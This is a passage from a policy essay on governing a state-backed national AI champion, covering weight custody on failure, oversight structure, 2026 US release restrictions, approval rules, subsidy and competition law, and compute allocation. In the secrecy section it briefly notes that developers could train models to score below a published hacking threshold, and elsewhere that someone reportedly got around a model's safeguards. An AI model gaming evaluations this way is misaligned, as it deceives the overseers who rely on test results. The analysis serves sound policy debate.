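The Swedish government refused to buy into Northvolt to save it, although the country's public pension funds lost nearly 6 billion kronor (about $600 million). In Germany, the form of payment affected how much the state lost. The state bank KfW had lent Northvolt €600 million, and German taxpayers had to cover the loan. Germany had also promised up to €700 million in grants for the German factory, but these were to be paid as construction progressed, so most of the money had not been spent when the company failed. An American start-up, Lyten, agreed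 in August 2025 to buy most of Northvolt's remaining assets in Sweden and Germany.

The state should plan for what would happen to the champion's chips, services and researchers if it failed. The chips would be easy to reuse, but they would lose value during a legal dispute over who owns them. The state could avoid that delay by owning them from the start. Hospitals and other users would need time to switch to another model, so the champion should keep enough cash in a separate account to run its services for six months. Its researchers would probably have offers from abroad within days, so the government could give domestic universities and companies money in advance to hire some of them.

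The weights need the most careful plan. A liquidator tries to raise as much money as possible for creditors, and the highest bidder for a powerful model may be someone who should not have it. Security could also weaken as staff leave and the company stops paying its suppliers. Before the state pays the first tranche, the contract should specify who takes custody of the weights if the company fails, who may buy them and when the custodian must delete every copy.

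## Dividing oversight between owner, regulator and board

Stopping rules, vetoes and plans for a champion's weights depend on the people who enforce them. If one ministry owned the champion, regulated it and bought its models, an official who found a dangerous fault in a new model would have to report it to the minister who had announced the investment and promised the model to hospitals.

### Why one ministry should not do all three jobs

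A ministry that acts as owner, regulator and board might regulate its own company too leniently. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, scenarica argues that this conflict is worse in AI than in earlier cases of state ownership. When the US government owned most of General Motors, it wanted a healthy carmaker both as shareholder and as regulator, but a regulator of frontier AI sometimes has to hold back a profitable product because it is dangerous. The contrast is less sharp than scenarica suggests, since car regulators also order expensive recalls, but an AI regulator could face this choice with every major release.

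A regulator can have the same conflict even when the state owns no shares. Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress split it up after critics accused it of neglecting safety. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the power company. Moving a champion's shares to another department would therefore not remove the conflict if the regulator still worked for the minister who promotes AI.

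The ministry might also be too hard on the champion's rivals. In early 2010, while the US government was still General Motors' main owner, the transport secretary told owners of recalled Toyotas to stop driving them, a remark he soon withdrew. His department then fined Toyota a record $16.4 million for reporting a defect late. Some of Toyota's defenders suspected that the government's stake in General Motors had influenced the fine. Toyota had been slow, and nobody showed that the stake played a part, but a regulator with no link to a competitor would have been more credible.

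Officials can also use regulation to steer a company. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that if a developer needs government approval to sell a model, officials can demand concessions in return, including limits on what the model may output.

A state that buys from a developer has another reason to put pressure on it. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic was willing to supply the US armed forces but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected, and in February 2026 it designated the company a supply chain risk, whereas an ordinary customer that disliked the terms could only have bought elsewhere.

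### Who should do what

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) is the main international standard for companies that governments control. It is not binding, but it recommends that governments clearly separate owning companies from regulating their markets, and that a single body act as owner. For an AI champion, a government could divide the work as follows.

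| Body | Its job | What it should stay out of |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership body | Holds the shares, publishes the state's aims and nominates directors | Safety rules, government contracts and the choice of research projects |
| Board | Approves the strategy, supervises managers, and appoints and removes the chief executive | Public aims that the owner has not published |
| Safety evaluator | Tests every developer's models to one standard | Holding shares or promoting the industry |
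| Buying departments | Choose between the champion and its rivals on price and quality | Supporting the champion through generous contracts |
| Legislature's auditor | Checks the spending and the results, and reports to elected members | Running or advising the company |

The OECD wants the owner to explain publicly why the state owns the company, set broad aims and then leave managers alone. A champion's aims could match the conditions for its last tranche of funding, which cover how close it is to the frontier and how much it sells in open competition. If ministers also want something unprofitable, such as a model that works well in Welsh, they should pay for it separately and publish the cost. Leicht's "czars" could not act as the ownership body, because their job is to argue for the project inside government.

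An owner can also be too distant. The British government owns all of the Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers for theft and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, a faulty computer system. Ministers who heard complaints replied that the Post Office ran its own operations, and they relied on its assurances that the software worked. Parliament overturned the convictions in 2024. An owner can safely leave a company's executives alone only if somebody outside the company can check what they say about its technology.

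### A board that can say no

The OECD recommends that the state choose directors for relevant skills, and that the chair and some of the other directors be independent of both the company and the state. Politicians who can affect the company's business should not sit on the board, and former ones should wait a fixed period before joining. Civil servants may serve if they have the right skills and no conflict of interest. For an AI champion, relevant skills would include AI research, computer security and running a large company.

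Staggered terms would make it harder for a new government to take over the board. Suppose nine directors serve six-year terms, and three leave every two years. A new government would need two rounds of appointments to choose a majority, which would take at least two years. The ownership body should be able to dismiss a director early only for serious misconduct or incompetence, and should publish its reasons.

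The OECD also wants the board to have the power to appoint and remove the chief executive, because managers listen mainly to whoever can dismiss them. In AI, employees may be able to undermine this power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 with almost no explanation, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A champion's board could face the same threat, so it should record its concerns about a chief executive as they arise and be ready to explain a dismissal to staff on the same day.

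### One safety standard for every developer

The evaluator should test the champion and its domestic and foreign rivals the same way, and set the pass mark before it sees the results. It also needs a budget that the ministry promoting AI can't cut after a critical report. A legislature could provide this by funding the evaluator directly for several years at a time.

The law has to specify which models need testing. Many proposals would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A developer knows how much it will use before training starts, but Tech Policy Press warns that later training can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the limit. Tech Policy Press proposes using computing power only to decide which models to examine. The evaluator would then test for dangerous capabilities, look for important changes after the main training, consider how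 widely the developer plans to release the model, and update the criteria as the technology changes.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that independent auditors can check whether developers keep to limits on how they build and release frontier models. If so, these auditors could oversee private companies and a state-backed champion equally well, without sitting on their boards.

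Britain has not separated these jobs very well. The Cabinet Office runs AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, and announces the Sovereign AI Fund's investments. This matters little while the fund's stakes are small, but separating the institute would be easier now than after the fund had put a billion pounds into one developer.

Favouritism might show up in the testing times. If the evaluator usually clears the champion's models in 10 days but takes 40 days to clear similar models from rivals, the auditor should ask why.

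### Where the OECD's guidelines fit an AI developer badly

The OECD wrote its guidelines for state-owned companies of all kinds, including railways, banks and power companies. Some of the advice would cause problems at a frontier AI laboratory.

- The guidelines tell the state to leave operations entirely to the company. A railway can reverse most bad operational decisions, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can never get them back. A few such decisions need approval from outside the company.
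- State-owned companies should publish their material risks and give all shareholders the same information at the same time. If a champion found a way to make its model design a weapon, it should tell the evaluator and a small group of legislators with security clearance, and publish the details only after fixing the problem.
- The owner should change its aims only if the company's mission changes fundamentally. That works for an AI developer only if its aims, like its tranche conditions, move with the frontier.
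- State-owned companies should not get data, energy, land or loans on better terms than private competitors. A champion usually gets exactly this kind of help. The government can at least publish what each favour costs.

The guidelines also exclude many champions, because they apply only to companies that the state controls. A 5 per cent stake would not normally count, and a golden share would count only if its vetoes gave the state decisive influence. A government with a small stake in its champion could therefore follow the guidelines and still have nothing to stop a minister from phoning the chief executive.

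### Freedom over pay, hiring, purchasing and research

A private company with a small state stake can usually set its own salaries and buy what it likes. A champion that the state controls may have to follow public-sector rules on pay, hiring and procurement, which could ruin it. Under those rules, it could not match the pay leading researchers get elsewhere. It would lose good candidates if hiring took six months, and it might have to run a long tender when a supplier offered chips for delivery next month. Its researchers also need to be able to drop a failing method without asking a ministry.

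British law already gives such freedoms to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. The 2022 act that created ARIA lets it favour projects with a high risk of failure. ARIA sets its own staff pay, and its programme directors, not ministers, choose which research to support. It doesn't have to follow the usual rules on public tenders, although an independent auditor reviews its purchases. Ministers appoint the chair, provide the money and can give ARIA instructions on national security grounds. The National Audit Office checks its accounts, and Parliament receives an annual report.

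A law for an AI champion could copy these freedoms over pay, hiring, purchasing and research. It should add security checks for anyone who can access the model's weights, though these would slow some hiring. Those who review purchases should look especially hard at deals with companies in which the champion's managers own shares.

Two other parts of the ARIA act would suit a champion less well. ARIA is exempt from Britain's freedom of information law because, ministers argued, requests would burden a small organisation. A champion with billions of pounds and models in hospitals should have to answer such requests, with exceptions for security and trade secrets. Ministers also can't dissolve ARIA until ten years after the act passed. A champion needs protection from political interference, but the state should still be able to withhold its next tranche of funding if it fails a test.

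ARIA has shown that a public body can work this way, but it has not faced the hardest problems of a frontier developer. It mostly funds other people's research and has no frontier model that anyone could steal or misuse.

### Control without ownership in the United States

The US government had no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI in June 2026, yet within a month it had controlled the release of both companies' best models.

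On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which called for secret tests of how well AI models can hack computers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

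The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered model or provide new money, and that major developers might decline to take part. The choice of the NSA is also awkward. The Cairo Review cites reports that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and an agency that benefits from having a powerful hacking tool almost to itself has a reason to keep it restricted. There is no evidence that this affected any decision, but a national champion would create the same conflict between the state's roles as buyer and regulator.

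On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it had to disable both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

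The government didn't publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reposted.

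By then OpenAI was also under restrictions. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the government worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 partners, with the government approving each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI also said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad release.

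China also controls private developers without owning most of them. The Cairo Review lists model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power among China's methods. The Chinese government could take over a leading laboratory more easily than the US government could, but it might lose the researchers who make the laboratory valuable.

A government that only wants to stop dangerous releases therefore doesn't need to buy shares. But the American measures could only delay or restrict models that private companies had already decided to build, and regulation can't create a frontier developer in a country that has none.

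### The government's reasons and the critics' case

According to DW, American officials worried that the new models could find software flaws that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including Russia's and China's, might exploit. Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In June the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

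Most critics object less to the government's power to restrict AI models than to the lack of rules for using it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that the action made later requests hard to refuse, so the voluntary system works like compulsory licensing. The president could block one company's model and clear a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the order created a licensing system in practice.

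Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the system opaque and "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The consultancy RANE (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

The delays were short, at 18 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI, but the secrecy around the White House's framework for reviewing models has lasted much longer. The White House finished the framework around 1 August and showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Small developers who haven't seen the rules can't prepare for them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

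In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had already sued for the text, the names of the companies and the legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

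On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them as a seven-page framework dated 31 July, a draft executive order and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

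Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Developers could train their models to score below a published hacking threshold, and spies could use a list of trusted partners to choose targets. But publishing the deadlines, the appeals process or the legal authority seems unlikely to help a foreign spy. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments, which matters to Britain because the AI Security Institute tests American models.

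At the start of December 2026, the system still depends on an executive order, an unpublished text and the companies' memory of what happened to Anthropic. A later president could change it without asking Congress. According to another Just Security article, courts would quickly block compulsory permits with no basis in statute, but that gives little protection to a company that prefers to comply quietly.

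### Decisions that need public consent

A champion should be able to make most decisions without outside approval. Three kinds of decision should require public consent because they can affect people who never chose to use its products, and because some of them cannot be reversed. Public consent here means that elected representatives decide, under published rules.

Parliament could vote on which kinds of military use to allow, such as translating intercepted messages or helping to choose targets. The armed forces could then sign individual contracts within those limits, and a new kind of use would need a new vote. In the American dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the limits depended on the company's terms and the Pentagon's bargaining power instead of on such a vote.

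The champion also needs consent to publish its model weights, sell them or give them to an ally. If the state holds a golden share with a veto over such transfers, the law should name the minister who can use the veto and require that minister to get the evaluator's advice first.

The last is the release of a model with dangerous capabilities, such as giving detailed help with biological weapons. The evaluator would report whether the model had crossed a threshold set by law, and a minister would decide whether to allow, limit or delay the release. If only trusted partners get access, the government should publish how it chooses them, and a committee that includes opposition members should see the partners' names.

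### The danger of directing the only champion

Whoever directs a lone champion could give their own party the best model, or secretly change how the champion's models answer political questions from millions of people. A leader who wants to break the law usually needs help from many officials, some of whom refuse or talk to journalists. AI agents could replace many of those officials. The champion's managers could also abuse its models, so safeguards have to bind both managers and ministers.

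Ministers should have to put every instruction to the champion in writing and publish it within a week, or show it to the committee with opposition members if it is secret. Britain already has a similar rule for spending. If a department's top civil servant thinks a payment is improper or poor value, the minister can insist only by giving a written direction, which the department normally publishes. In June 2015 two ministers directed the Cabinet Office to pay £3 million to the charity Kids Company against official advice, and the charity closed within weeks. The rule didn't prevent the mistake, but the published direction showed that the ministers were responsible for it.

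Sensitive uses should need several approvals. If each of three people would wrongly approve an abusive request one time in five, and they judge independently, all three will approve it less than 1 per cent of the time. If the same minister appoints all three and can dismiss them, they may approve it nearly as often as one person would. Requiring more approvals also blocks more proper requests. If each person wrongly refuses a proper request one time in 20, about one proper request in seven will fail. A government should therefore require several approvals only for a few dangerous uses, and choose the three people from different institutions, such as a judge, the evaluator and a minister.

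Staff are likely to notice abuse first, so they need a safe way to report it. The law could let them take any document to the evaluator or the committee, whatever their contract says, and bar the company from cancelling their shares in retaliation. Staff who do secret work also need a named person to whom they can legally report. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act, officials and government contractors who disclose certain secrets without permission can go to prison, and they can't defend themselves by showing that the disclosure was in the public interest.

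Finally, companies and citizens need to be able to go to court. The American export law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules of judicial review, so Anthropic would have found the June order hard to challenge. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, and perhaps to give itself the power to overturn one. Judges can hear secret evidence in private, but a company can't answer evidence it never sees, so the court should appoint a lawyer with security clearance to test the government's case.

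### Keeping the delay short

So many overseers could slow the champion badly. If three bodies in turn each took three weeks to review a new model, the champion would wait nine weeks. A developer trying to stay within six months of the frontier would lose about a third of its margin. Managers might also avoid useful projects that needed too many approvals.

The bodies could review the model at the same time, which would cut the wait to three weeks. They could also start testing early versions before training ends. The law could limit the approval requirement to a short list of decisions. If the champion developed 12 versions in a year and two crossed a danger threshold, it could release the other ten without waiting for approval.

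| Decision | Who must agree | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of military use | Parliament, after advice from the evaluator | 60 days |
| Use within the kinds that Parliament allows | The defence ministry and the champion's board | 14 days |
| Transfer of weights | The minister responsible for the veto, after advice from the evaluator | 30 days |
| Release of a model above a danger threshold | A minister, after a report from the evaluator | 21 days, with one extension of 14 |
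| Anything else | The champion's managers or board | None |

The law also has to specify what happens when an overseer misses a deadline. Automatic approval would let a dangerous model through because the testers were busy, while automatic refusal would let an official block a release by doing nothing. A late decision could instead go to the prime minister, who would have five working days to decide and publish the reasons. Only Parliament could consent to a new military use.

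Emergencies need a faster rule. The government could suspend any developer's model immediately, but it would have to give the company written reasons within 48 hours and persuade a court after 14 days to extend the suspension. Under that rule, the American government would have had to justify the Anthropic order to a judge on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.

Testers sometimes need more time than the limits allow to find a serious fault, which is a good reason to give the evaluator enough staff and computing power before the champion's first large model is ready. Ministers may also add to the list of reserved decisions, since every scandal gives them a reason to. Parliament could insist on voting on each addition, which would lapse after three years unless members voted to keep it.

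## Keeping the market open and checking that it stays open

A champion can pass every safety test and still leave other developers without chips, customers or investors. Competitive neutrality is the principle that a firm's link to the state should not give it an undue advantage over rivals. OECD countries adopted a recommendation on it in May 2021, and the OECD's *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit* explains how to apply it to competition law, regulation, public purchasing, state support and payments for public services. The recommendation covers both private and state-owned firms, so it applies even if the state owns 5 per cent of the champion or none of it. The OECD's guidelines for state-owned companies usually do not apply in those cases.

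*Competitive Neutrality* (Smith, Healey and Bai, 2023) quotes the central promise to "ensure competitive neutrality to the maximum extent practicable" unless an overriding public objective requires otherwise. A government that backs a champion has such an objective, so it can't treat every developer alike. It can still specify which advantages the champion needs and offer everything else to rivals on equal terms.

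State-owned companies often borrow cheaply because lenders expect the state to rescue them, so Australia makes them pay the state the difference between their interest costs and what a similar private company would pay. Under the same rule, if a champion borrowed £500 million at 4 per cent and a similar private developer would have paid 7 per cent, the champion would owe the state £15 million a year. The payment removes this advantage over rivals, although the champion's managers may still expect a rescue.

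### Subsidy law in the European Union and Britain

The EU's main treaty bans state aid that distorts competition by favouring particular firms and affects trade between member states. The ban covers cheap loans, tax breaks and guarantees as well as grants, but has exceptions for some public policy goals, according to the Council of the EU. In those cases, the European Commission weighs the aid's benefits against the damage to competition.

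State money does not count as aid if a private investor would have provided it on the same terms. The OECD toolkit describes four ways to show this. The state can invest at the same time as private investors and share their risks and rewards, as long as the private investors provide a significant part of the money. It can also hold an open tender, compare the price with similar private deals, or show that it expects the return a private investor would demand.

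For example, private investors might pay £50 million for 5 per cent of a champion. If the state pays £50 million for another 5 per cent on the same day, it gives no aid. If it gets only 2 per cent for its £50 million, the £30 million it overpaid is aid. The test is harder to apply to a laboratory that no private investor will fund, which is also where a government has the best reason to step in. The aid must then fall under one of the treaty's exceptions, and the Commission can attach conditions. When it approved the rescue of the bank Dexia in 2010, it made Dexia sell some subsidiaries and banned it from buying other companies. A similar ban would stop an AI champion from using public money to buy its domestic rivals.

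Britain replaced the EU system with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. According to the UK government's *Subsidy Control rules*, support is a subsidy if it meets all four parts of a test:

- It comes from public resources.
- It gives a firm something that the firm could not have got on commercial terms.
- It goes to some firms and not others.
- It can affect competition or investment in Britain, or international trade or investment.

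A public body that wants to pay a subsidy must check it against seven principles. The subsidy should fix a market failure or an unfairness, cost no more than necessary, and change what the recipient does. It should not normally pay for things the recipient would have funded anyway. The public body should use a subsidy only if no less distorting method would achieve its goal. It should also keep the harm to competition as small as possible and expect the benefits to outweigh that harm.

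Outside a few sensitive sectors, public authorities must refer any subsidy of more than £25 million to the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of Britain's competition authority. The UK government's *UK subsidy control statutory guidance* records that ministers raised this threshold from £10 million in August 2025. The unit has 30 working days to publish its opinion, but it cannot stop the payment. A rival can ask a tribunal to stop it, usually within a month after the subsidy appears on a public database. The tribunal can order the champion to repay an unlawful subsidy, but it does not judge whether the subsidy was a good idea.

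These rules would cover a £10 billion champion much better than they cover the Sovereign AI Fund. The Scottish Government's *Subsidy control* guidance explains that shares bought on market terms are unlikely to be subsidies. Free computing time is a subsidy, but the fund's maximum of a million chip-hours would be worth £2 million at an assumed price of £2 an hour, far below the £25 million threshold. If the fund gives the time under a published scheme, rivals can challenge the scheme but not individual awards that follow its rules.

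The Act also bans unlimited guarantees, so ministers can't formally promise to pay whatever a champion owes. They also can't make a grant conditional on buying British goods, so they can't require a subsidised laboratory to use Fractile's chips.

Heavy support at home can also cause a champion trouble abroad. A British developer bidding for an EU public contract worth €250 million or more would have to declare the financial contributions it had received from the British state in the previous three years. The Commission could then demand changes or block the award.

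### What competition law can and can't do

Merger law can stop a champion from buying its strongest rival, and the law on abuse of dominance can stop it from using its power over an essential product to shut rivals out (foreclosure). Both laws apply to companies, so neither prevents a ministry from giving the champion most of the public chips. A new champion may also be too small to count as dominant until its rivals have left the market.

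In some countries, ministers can overrule the competition authority and approve a merger for reasons beyond competition. The OECD's *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026) lists France, Germany and Spain among them. Germany used this power in 2002, after its competition authority blocked the energy company E.ON from taking over Ruhrgas, the country's largest gas importer. The government allowed the deal, arguing that a larger company could secure gas supplies more reliably. Much of Ruhrgas's business later became part of Uniper, which depended so heavily on Russian gas that Germany had to nationalise it in 2022. Germany might have bought as much Russian gas without the merger, but the merger did not provide the security that ministers had promised.

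The OECD, like CSET, thinks that having several suppliers often improves security. It also suggests a useful way to divide decisions between competition authorities and ministers. A competition authority can judge whether a merger would leave the army with only one supplier, but it cannot assess intelligence about a foreign government's plans, so ministers should decide questions that depend on such intelligence and answer for their decisions.

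### Security exemptions

Some countries let governments set competition law aside for security reasons. The EU's exemption covers only military goods, while India's covers national security and the public interest in general. As far as the OECD knows, Israel has used its exemption once, for offshore gas fields in 2015. The United States lets companies coordinate under approved defence agreements, which the Justice Department reviews.

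Section 45 of Britain's 2022 Act exempts subsidies given to safeguard national security from all the subsidy control requirements. Such subsidies need no check against the seven principles, no referral and no entry in the public database, so a rival may never learn that they exist.

Public purchasing has a similar gap. The UK government's *Protecting the UK’s national security through public procurement* (2026) names AI as one of four critical sectors, alongside shipbuilding, steel and energy infrastructure. Departments can drop the usual competition and transparency rules for a contract if national security requires it. They have to decide case by case and record their reasons, and they can't use the exemption just for economic advantage. But the law does not define national security, and the guidance counts economic security and slow, long-term threats as part of it.

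A general-purpose model makes these exemptions easy to stretch, since the same model can plan an air defence and draft a hospital letter. A government could avoid this by paying for secret military work under the exemption and for the underlying commercial model under the ordinary rules. The legislature's auditor, with security clearance, could check that officials had not moved ordinary costs into the secret budget.

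### Dividing 10,000 public chips

The simplest way to protect rivals is to limit how much public compute the champion can use. Suppose a public pool has 10,000 chips, the number South Korea plans to buy for its frontier programme. The champion wants 9,000, five other developers want 1,000 each, and 100 university teams want ten each.

| User | Chips without a cap | Chips with a 40 per cent cap |
|---|---|---|
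| Champion | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Other developers | 1,000, enough for one of the five | 5,000, enough for all five |
| University teams | 0 | 1,000, enough for all 100 |

The cap slows training. A run that takes 60 days on 9,000 chips would take 135 days on 4,000 if the work divides perfectly. That delay of two and a half months is serious for a developer trying to stay within six months of the frontier.

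Measuring the cap over a year removes most of that delay. The champion's 40 per cent would come to 1.46 million chip-days, and the training run needs 540,000. The champion could use 8,000 chips for 68 days and still have almost two-thirds of its allowance left. The other users would have only 2,000 chips during those days but would get the missing time back later.

Those 2,000 chips matter because some users can't wait. An Indian consultant quoted in Business Standard estimates that more than 60 per cent of the start-ups asking for subsidised chips want them to run models for customers, although training still uses about 80 per cent of chip-hours. A start-up can postpone a training run for two months, but switching off its chatbot for that long would lose it its customers. Someone other than the champion should decide who gets the open share, and unused time should go to whoever is next in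 the queue.

The European Union has set a much lower limit. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a contest to fund one frontier model. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) reports that the winner, a group led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The group can use up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*. Other users will barely notice so small a share, but it is much less certain that it is enough to bring a model of more than 400 billion parameters close to the frontier.

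### Contracts, data and staff

Exclusive public contracts do the most harm when they last longer than the models they cover. A government can promise demand without promising it to one firm. For example, it could commit to spending £100 million a year for ten years on AI for hospitals, and hold a new competition for the contract every two years. Investors would then know that the government would keep buying, though no developer could count on winning.

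Holding a new competition achieves little if hospitals find it too difficult to switch models. Contracts should require a standard interface, so that a hospital can change models without rewriting its own software. The hospital should also own its instructions to the model, its test cases and the records it used to adapt the model, so that a rival could adapt a different model with the same material. Hospitals could practise switching once a year.

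A government should offer public data to every qualified developer on the same day, at the same price and under the same security rules. For medical records, this could mean a secure computer system where developers train their models but can't copy the data. The government can turn away a company that would not protect patients' privacy, but it should not turn one away for competing with the champion.

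A publicly funded champion should not use noncompete clauses, so that its staff are free to join competitors. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some London researchers on paid leave for up to a year to stop them from joining rivals, and a year is most of a generation of models. The champion could still forbid staff to take its code or model weights with them. Some trade secrets would leak anyway, which would give it a little less reason to invest in research. But California has refused to enforce most noncompete clauses since the nineteenth century, and its technology companies have done well.

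### A price that leaves rivals no profit

Many rivals will build applications on the champion's model, so they will be buying from a company they compete with. Suppose the champion charges rivals 10 for the model access that each sale requires, and sells its own application for 12. Both the champion and a rival have other costs of 3 per sale. The rival's total cost is 13, so it loses 1 on every sale if it matches the champion's price, even though it is just as efficient. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The test is whether the gap between the champion's two prices, here 2, covers an efficient rival's other costs, here 3.

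The champion also gives up money. If running the model costs it 4 per sale, it earns 6 by supplying a rival and only 5 by selling its own application, and this difference of 1 stays the same whatever the model costs to run. A champion that keeps giving up this money may be hoping to raise its prices after its rivals have gone, and public funding makes it easier to wait. But there can be innocent explanations. For example, if its other costs are really 1.5, its application is cheaper to provide, and an equally efficient rival would make a profit of 0.5.

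The champion could end the squeeze by cutting the access price to 9 or raising its own price to 13. A regulator should normally prefer the lower access price, because raising the champion's own price makes customers pay more. The regulator also has to check more than prices, because the champion could give rivals an older model or slower answers, or let its own application team use a new model three months early. Rivals should get the same version on the same day, with the same quality of service, as the champion's own team.

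Abuse-of-dominance cases are too slow to be the only protection for a champion's rivals. Competitors complained in 1999 that Deutsche Telekom was charging them more for access to its local lines than it charged its own retail customers, a practice known as a margin squeeze. The European Commission fined it €12.6 million in 2003, and the last appeal failed in 2010. An AI start-up could fail well before a case that long ended. American law gives rivals even less help, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals can't be liable for a margin squeeze alone.

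Separating model-building from applications makes such behaviour easier to see. In the mildest form, the champion keeps separate accounts, and its application team pays the same 10 as everyone else. The team's accounts would then show a loss of 1 per sale. A stronger form is to put the model in a separate company, and the strongest is to give that company different owners. BT put its local telephone network into a separate division, Openreach, in 2006. Rivals kept complaining that Openreach favoured BT, and in 2017 BT agreed to make it a legally separate company.

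The same choice arises with cloud computing. Comte and Crofts reported that the European Commission was investigating whether to extend its rules for large digital platforms to cloud businesses, and that Mistral's chief executive had talked to the EU competition commissioner about competition with those businesses. Mistral now sells computing as well as models. Mistral says its platform will also run other developers' open models, starting with one from the Chinese company Z.ai. A government could require its champion's cloud to run such models on equal terms.

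Full separation could weaken a small champion that has to compete with Google, which makes chips, models and applications. Separate accounts are probably enough at first. The government could set a date to review them and require a legal split if rivals were still getting worse terms.

### Shared provision in place of a closed champion

Some proposals avoid most of these problems by paying for things that every developer can use. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) argues that Britain can't afford to compete at the frontier and should create a national open-source AI lab instead. The lab would adapt open models for fields such as health and science, prepare public datasets, build shared tools for departments and maintain the free software that other AI systems depend on. It would grow out of the Incubator for AI, a government team that already builds such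 tools, and would have a small permanent staff and short fellowships for outside programmers.

This plan suits a country that mainly wants better public services, and it would cost far less than building a frontier model. It would not protect Britain if foreign companies stopped publishing good models, because the lab would have nothing new to adapt. It could also crowd out some firms. A start-up that sells software for testing hospital AI, for example, would struggle if the lab gave similar software away. The lab should therefore concentrate on tools that companies have little reason to build.

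*Public AI*, a summary of a report by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank Open Future, goes further. It wants open components, a stated public purpose and democratic control, and describes six levels of publicness, from commercial services with some public features to a fully public system. It proposes action on three layers:

- For compute, governments would give researchers and open-source developers access to public machines, on condition that they serve the public interest.
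- For data, they would pay for high-quality datasets, especially in languages that existing ones neglect, and set up shared bodies to control access to sensitive records.
- For models, they would fund small specialised systems and a few large "capstone" models that stay open permanently.

The report says public AI should not try to compete with commercial systems, but it also calls for capstone models as close as possible to the frontier. Those aims conflict once a free capstone model is good enough for companies to use instead of a commercial one. That might be an acceptable tradeoff, but the government would still be deciding which commercial models could survive, much as it does when it backs a champion.

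In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, made a broader proposal in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. The US government would own and run cloud computing, data and models, so that it would not depend on a few companies. It would also regulate private AI companies like public utilities. They would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and the government could separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers from one another. The paper draws a comparison with a railway that owns a coal mine and charges other mines prohibitive prices to carry their coal.

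### Lockwood's criticism of public AI

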